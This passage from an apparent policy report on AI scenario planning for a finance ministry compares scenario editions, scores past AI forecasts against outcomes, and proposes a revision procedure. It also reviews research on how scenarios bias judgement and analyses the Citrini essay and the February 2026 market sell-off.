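The 2026 team kept the general method, the 2030 date and the rule against including new UK policy, and decided that the original critical uncertainties were still broadly right. It rewrote the evidence and all the stories because AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown, and relations between the leading countries had changed. It also split off labour displacement and moved limits on computing power and data from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability.

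The earlier scenario "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the team no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even if models hardly improved, developers could find new ways to build them into products. "Take-Off" combined two of the earlier scenarios, and its security score fell from 4 to 1.

Scores from the two editions are not comparable, because each scale starts from what was plausible when the team drew it up. "AI 'Wild West'" scored 3 for capability and its successor, "Open Frontier", scores only 1. Yet AI writes nearly all code in "Open Frontier", while the capability section of the older story is mostly about convincing text, video and cloned voices. A reader comparing only the scores would conclude that the team had become more pessimistic about the technology. The new edition is also slightly inconsistent, giving "Slow Burn" an access score of 3 in the story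 and 2 in the annex on what changed. A dated log of revisions would help prevent both problems.

### Forecasts scored against 18 months of progress

Other people's forecasts also became outdated quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes a table comparing predictions about AI with what had happened by October 2026. Some of the predictions are Todd's own, which were more optimistic than most.

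| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
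| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

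Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027. However, his median revenue forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic.

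Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster trend in fact continued. The second was misjudging how test scores rise. When progress is exponential, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon.

These misses are less independent than they look, since better models raise maths scores, programming scores and revenue together. Todd also picked which forecasts to score. But the errors are large and nearly all in the same direction, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

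For economic scenarios, the last row of the table may matter most. Forecasters who were years off on the speed of AI progress were still right about GDP and jobs, partly because they predicted little change over 18 months, which is an easy prediction to get right. Their accuracy also fits the view that adoption and economic effects can lag well behind capability. A ministry that learns that AI is progressing faster than expected should revise its capability assumptions first and wait for separate evidence before revising the others.

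Progress in a detailed scenario can also be too fast. In *AI 2027*, a story published in 2025, AI reaches superintelligence within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the story's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent, based on preliminary evidence. The estimate depends on the method, since the February data gave 58 to 66 percent when they averaged by category but a median of 84 percent when they counted each prediction separately.

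The same story underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A single multiplier for "the pace of AI" would hide that the story was too slow on revenue but too fast on technical progress.

Politics may be even harder to anticipate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including the move from chatbots to agents, but most of its predictions about politics, international relations and culture did not. Nardo expects these areas to influence AI increasingly. If that's right, the ministry should check its assumptions about regulation and public opinion at least as often as those about technology.

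### An early-2026 set by the end of the year

A scenario may be out of date by the time it is published. In "Progress stalls", one of the trajectories that Hobbs and colleagues published for the OECD in February 2026, AI reaches the level of 4-hour software tasks in 2030. Leading models had already passed that level when the trajectories came out.

In "Progress slows", the length of tasks that AI completes half the time reaches 2 days in mid-2030. The OECD's arithmetic implies 24-hour days, so this means 48 hours of work, two doublings from the 12 hours that leading models had reached in February 2026. If the length doubled every seven months, AI would reach 48 hours in April 2027. At the faster recent pace of three and a half months per doubling, it would do so around September 2026. Both dates are extrapolations, but even the later one is three years ahead of the scenario. Tasks that AI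 completes 80 percent of the time are much shorter.

"Progress stalls" also fits mathematics poorly. In that scenario, AI scores no higher than 3 out of 5 for problem solving in 2030, but according to Todd, it had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. AI may still be weak at other kinds of problem, and the low scores for robotics could last much longer. But at least for software and mathematics, the OECD set no longer has a slow scenario.

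### Whether a missed figure discredits a scenario

Scenario writers can reply that scenarios are not forecasts. If a ministry writes five different futures for 2030, at least four will turn out wrong, and that is no reason to criticise the ministry. Scoring "Slow Burn" as a prediction would ignore that the set is meant to cover several possible futures.

This defence works well for an individual scenario but less well for a whole set. Planners choose a slow scenario to test their plans against slow progress. Once AI has passed that scenario's 2030 level, they are testing against progress that has already happened. It is fairer to judge a set by whether events are still inside its range and whether it still leaves room for surprises in both directions.

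Well-defined scenarios stay useful longer. The UK Government Office for Science described outcomes in 2030, such as which tasks people still do better than AI, because details about particular models could soon be out of date. Its slow-progress scenarios have lasted better than the OECD's 4-hour figure. In them, people are still better than AI at negotiating, setting goals and open-ended work in 2030, which an AI's score on a maths test can't disprove.

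Part of the description was out of date within months. In the two slow scenarios, AI remains limited at producing new insights. AI far outperforms experts in mathematics in the middle scenario, where AI progress continues. By October 2026, AI's results in mathematics already looked more like the middle scenario. The department could fix the slow scenarios by applying the limit only to fields where answers can't be checked automatically, and keep everything else.

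An outcome-based definition lasts because it isn't tied to a specific test, but this also makes it a poor signpost. People will argue for years about whether AI "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks", while anyone can check whether it completes a 48-hour software task. It seems best to define the scenario by outcomes and attach a few measurable indicators, which planners can replace without rewriting the story.

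### A procedure for revising the set

The finance ministry could run its revisions as follows. The dates and thresholds are only examples.

1. Each quarter, officials record every signpost next to the value that each scenario implies for that date, instead of comparing it only with the 2030 value.
2. Each year, three months before the budget, they review the whole set, including the drivers and the reasons for rejecting other futures.
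3. They start an early review if AI passes the 2030 level of the slowest scenario, if a signpost falls outside the range of all the scenarios twice in a row, or if something important happens that no scenario allowed for.
4. They log each failed assumption, with the date, the evidence and what they changed.
5. They test existing policies again in every scenario that has changed.

The OECD scenarios would have triggered an early review in the month they came out. The first set of UK scenarios would have had its first annual review in late 2024, before publication, so the team could have corrected the turning points for 2025 in time.

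Officials should set the thresholds before they see the data. Otherwise they can easily explain away an awkward figure or move the threshold just beyond it. When models approach the maximum score on a test, as they have on FrontierMath at 94 percent, officials should run its replacement alongside it for a while so that they can connect the two series.

The log might begin like this:

| Failed assumption | What happened | Change to the set |
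|---|---|---|
| A shortage of data centres makes developers turn to narrow AI in 2025 (UK, 2023) | Investment more than doubled and general-purpose AI improved | Treat a shortage as a possible delay, not as a change of direction |
| AI's software tasks level off at 4 hours (OECD, February 2026) | They had already reached 12 hours | Start the slow scenario from the latest measurement |
| AI is still limited at new insights in 2030 (UK, June 2026) | AI solved hundreds of open maths problems by October 2026 | Apply the limit only where answers are hard to check |
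| The leading AI company's revenue reaches $38 billion a year by September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Anthropic reached about $65 billion | Track revenue separately from capability |

A log like this can show whether a team keeps making the same kind of mistake. Two of the four entries underestimated AI's abilities, so the ministry might ask someone to argue for a faster version of each scenario at the next review. The ministry should also record assumptions that held up, such as the small effect on GDP so far, so that it doesn't learn only from its errors.

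Revising scenarios too often also causes problems. The UK set is meant to give all departments a common starting point, which they lose if the health department tests its plans against the March edition and the finance ministry uses the June one. The ministry should number each edition, record which one it used for each decision, and keep the old ones. Between annual reviews, it can usually update a starting value or replace a signpost without changing the stories.

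## How scenario work affects judgement

The finance ministry's scenarios are worth the effort only if officials judge better after using them. It is hard to establish this from an organisation's results, because one that plans with scenarios may do well for other reasons. One field study found that firms using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but successful firms may be more likely to take up the method. Researchers have therefore mostly tested how scenarios change people's confidence and choices, which is a narrower question.

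### Experiments on confidence and choice

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that wage-tax revenue in 2031 will be between 2 and 6 percent below today's. If the official judges uncertainty well, nine in ten of the ranges they give with that confidence will contain the right figure, but most people's ranges contain it far less often.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested how scenarios affect people's confidence in their forecasts. MBA students forecast business matters of their own choosing, such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than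 a control group who hadn't. Schoemaker had no control group, but the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting, so it isn't obvious which result to trust.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A minister with this bias might approve a reform that "keeps 90 percent of office jobs" but reject one that "loses 10 percent" of them. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

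In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied how scenarios affect experienced people's judgement of real decisions. At day-long workshops in three American transport agencies, company executives, consultants and government planners judged investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, each expert said beforehand whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to groups, each with its own scenario and a similar mix of employers. The experts discussed their scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and answered the questions again. They then heard the results from every scenario and answered once more.

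At the second agency, an ocean port, the experts changed 69 percent of their judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but their average confidence was 81 percent both times. The first workshop, at a state transport department, gave a similar result. The scenarios apparently changed many of the experts' opinions without changing how confident they were overall.

When port experts changed their minds about an investment, the change usually followed the scenario they had worked on. If their group had found the investment useful, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour, and if the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent were against it. Experts who had started out certain changed their judgements less often, only 37 percent of the time, though they had no room to become more certain.

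In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four ways of investing in each type of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. They picked the least flexible option 65 percent of the time before the exercise and 50 percent afterwards. Choices of the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 percent.

These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers just from being asked twice. The same people also voted on which investments were useful and then filled in the questionnaire, so some agreement between the two was to be expected. The questionnaire in the third workshop identified the more flexible options, which may have hinted at the answer. I would put more weight on a comparison without these problems.

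In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, and gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, mainly, it seems, because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Choosing a robust strategy requires that attention, but it could also make a ministry too cautious.

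Scenarios may also help people give up a strategy that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation who imagined several futures were more likely to switch strategies, partly because they came to believe in the new one. But players had to switch to succeed, so the experiment couldn't show whether scenarios lead people to abandon a strategy that still works.

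Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed", which seems right. The experiments give fairly good reason to think that scenarios change what people choose, but much less reason to think that they make forecasts more accurate. Nobody can soon check the accuracy of forecasts for decisions that run for 30 years.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Detail is part of what makes a scenario persuasive, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations was. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average,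 although both events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

The same thing can happen with an AI scenario. Suppose officials read one in which cheap, reliable AI agents arrive by 2028, banks and insurers then replace staff with them, and office employment falls by a tenth by 2031. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step in the story | Probability, given the steps before it |
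|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable agents arrive by 2028 | 40% |
| Banks and insurers replace staff with them | 50% |
| Office employment falls by a tenth by 2031 | 50% |

The whole story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Office employment could also fall by a tenth for other reasons, such as a long recession. If those reasons add 4 percentage points, the probability of the fall is 14 percent, and no version of the story that includes the fall can be more likely than that.

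An official absorbed in the story may assume the agents will arrive and judge only what follows. That gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, which is the probability of the job losses if the agents arrive, rather than their overall probability.

But detail can be useful information. An official who had given the fall in employment a 5 percent chance might learn from the story about a way it could happen that they had overlooked. If they now give the story a 10 percent chance, they should raise their estimate for the fall to at least 10 percent. It is an error to rate the story as more likely than the fall itself, but not to revise an estimate after reading it.

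### Imagining too many futures

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. The more futures they imagined in detail, the more probability they gave to each, until the probabilities added up to more than one. Only one of several mutually exclusive futures can happen, so at least some of those probabilities were too high.

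The exercise most affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, dismissed more of the stories. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their open-mindedness made it easy for them to find each new story believable. An organisation that picks open-minded people for its scenario team, as most would, may therefore be picking those most susceptible to this effect.

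This could affect the finance ministry's budget. Suppose an official estimates the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, spends a day on a detailed scenario for each, and then estimates the chances again.

| AI progress | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| Rapid | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

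Scaling the probabilities so they add up to 100 percent makes them consistent, but the official's estimate of the chance of rapid progress has still more than doubled, even though the official has learned nothing new about AI. The £1 billion tax reform discussed earlier was worth its cost if the probability of rapid progress was above 12.5 percent, so a day of scenario work would be enough to get it approved.

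Schoemaker knew that scenarios exploit such biases and saw this as an advantage. When people are too sure of one future, the bias created by a vivid story about another can offset their overconfidence. A story about rapid progress may bring an official who gives it a 1 percent chance closer to the truth, but it will worsen the estimate of an official who had already judged the chance well.

There is some evidence about what people expect of AI before they do scenario work. The forecasters in Todd's comparison mostly underestimated technical progress but were right about the economy. They probably needed help imagining faster progress, but a vivid story about mass unemployment in 2026 would only have made their economic forecasts worse.

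The ministry can get some of the benefit of scenario work with less risk by asking officials for probabilities before they read any stories. Officials should assign probabilities to a few broad outcomes that don't overlap, then estimate them again after reading, making sure they add up to 100 percent each time. Anyone who changes a figure should give the fact or argument behind the change in terms that make sense to someone who hasn't read the story.

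### Who writes the scenarios

Experts' opinions tend to follow the scenario they are shown, so it matters who wrote it. AI companies, consultancies and campaigners all publish scenarios, and all have reasons to favour some futures over others. An AI company may want investors to expect enormous growth. A consultancy can sell advice on preparing for upheaval, and a campaign for stricter rules gets more attention if the danger looks close.

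An author can steer readers through the choice of scenarios, even when every figure is correct. In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, so a reader looking for a middle estimate will probably settle on 8.3. A sceptic could use the same model to publish scenarios with gains of almost zero, 1.6 percent and 8.3 percent, which would make 1.6 the middle. An enthusiast could publish 8.3 percent, 32.4 percent and a still higher figure, so that 32.4 looked moderate.

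Some critics think there is a problem beyond the choice of range. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that technology leaders and investors promote a kind of fiction about AGI that people don't recognise as fiction because it comes with the authority of science. Its promises are so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them now. Meanwhile, they attract money and make the technology look inevitable and regulation obsolete. On this view, the uncertainty helps the promoters because investors with quite different hopes can all believe in the same vague future.

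This describes some company statements well and explains why a prediction can be influential for years without anyone testing it. But the paper is theoretical and rests on selected statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much those statements changed investment or policy. It also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is harder to maintain after AI's recent results in mathematics and software. The argument applies much less to scenarios with dates and figures, such as *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade because it included predictions for 2025.

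The main defence of scenarios written by people with a stake in AI is that readers can check the published assumptions. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can make capital scarcer in its model and see the average wage in the substantial scenario fall instead of rise. An anonymous expert panel with no stake in AI would be harder to correct if it didn't publish its reasoning. Still, few ministers will rerun a model, and they can't find what it leaves out by rerunning it. A ministry would do better to compare sets of scenarios by authors with different interests and look for futures that appear in only one set.

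### Checking the Citrini essay

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, shows how such checking works and what its limits are. It was published on Substack on 22 February 2026 and is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace office workers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on mortgages, while software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls by 38 percent. According to OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the essay opens with the statement that it is "a scenario, not a prediction".

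The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent in a year, whereas the essay described software jobs as already collapsing. It also noted that daily use of generative AI at work was fairly stable. Finally, it argued that if firms tried to replace office workers very quickly, they would need so much computing power that its price might rise above the cost of the workers.

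The job figures are a fair response to claims about early 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2028. The point about computing power is stronger because it concerns the mechanism. The essay's weak spot is speed. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment doesn't reach 11.9 percent until 2030, a year and a half after the essay's date. The economist Anil Kashyap similarly objected that large organisations can't change as fast as the essay requires.

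However, Citadel went too far in arguing that the crisis could happen only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of their income. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers lose £100 billion in wages, of which they would have spent £90 billion, and that profits rise by £110 billion. If the owners spend or invest £70 billion of that, total spending still falls by £20 billion. The owners would have to save a lot for this to happen, but far less than all of their income.

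### Did the essay move the market?

On Monday, 23 February, the day after the essay appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The timing fits, but several other things happened at about the same time.

City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* warns that Citrini's essay was not the only cause of Monday's fall. President Trump had announced on Saturday that new tariffs would be 15 percent instead of 10. Choe (2026), in the Associated Press market report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, attributes the fall to the tariffs and to fears about companies that AI might harm, and doesn't mention Citrini. Anthropic also announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs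 in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM computers. Private credit was under strain too. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* notes that the fund manager Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before.

The explanations in these reports and in The Edge Singapore differ from share to share.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Explanation in the market reports |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
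| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | Another new Anthropic tool, which finds security flaws in code |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Holdings in software companies, after the news about Blue Owl |
| DoorDash and American Express | Over 6.5% | The Citrini essay |

The falls in DoorDash and American Express shares are the best evidence that the essay had an effect, since a COBOL tool gives investors little reason to sell shares in a food delivery company. But the reports show only that the shares fell while the essay was circulating.

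Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the index opened almost unchanged on Monday and even rose briefly before falling, though the essay had been out since Sunday. This doesn't settle the matter, because investors may not have been much worried by the essay, or most of them may not have read it yet.

The sell-off had also started earlier. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports that the S&P 500 fell by 1.6 percent on 12 February as investors sold companies that AI might harm. That drop was larger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before the essay. So the essay can't have started the sell-off, though it may have deepened it or spread it to new companies. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* calls the essay "one catalyst", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

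A better test would compare the companies named in the essay with similar companies it left out, minute by minute, and exclude any companies affected by the tariffs or by Anthropic's announcements. None of the market reports includes such a test.

Finance experts were not convinced by the idea behind the sell-off either. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of firms with many office workers. With responses weighted by confidence, 10 percent agreed, 29 percent disagreed and 61 percent were uncertain.

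A scenario can affect prices even if investors don't believe it, because those who expect others to sell have good reason to sell first. Lower prices can then harm companies by raising their borrowing costs. A software company that has to renew £500 million of loans at 9 percent interest instead of 7 pays an extra £10 million a year, and may default even if it never loses a customer to AI. A scenario can also help prevent what it describes, for example if lenders read about a wave of defaults and ask borrowers to hold more cash. In both cases, the outcome is weak evidence of how plausible the scenario was when it was written.

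A finance ministry has more authority than a newsletter, so it should expect its scenarios to have larger effects. The Bank of England published its hypothetical market crash together with its finding that British banks could cope, which gave readers a reason not to panic. The ministry could likewise publish its most alarming scenario alongside the measures it would take and has already set aside money for.
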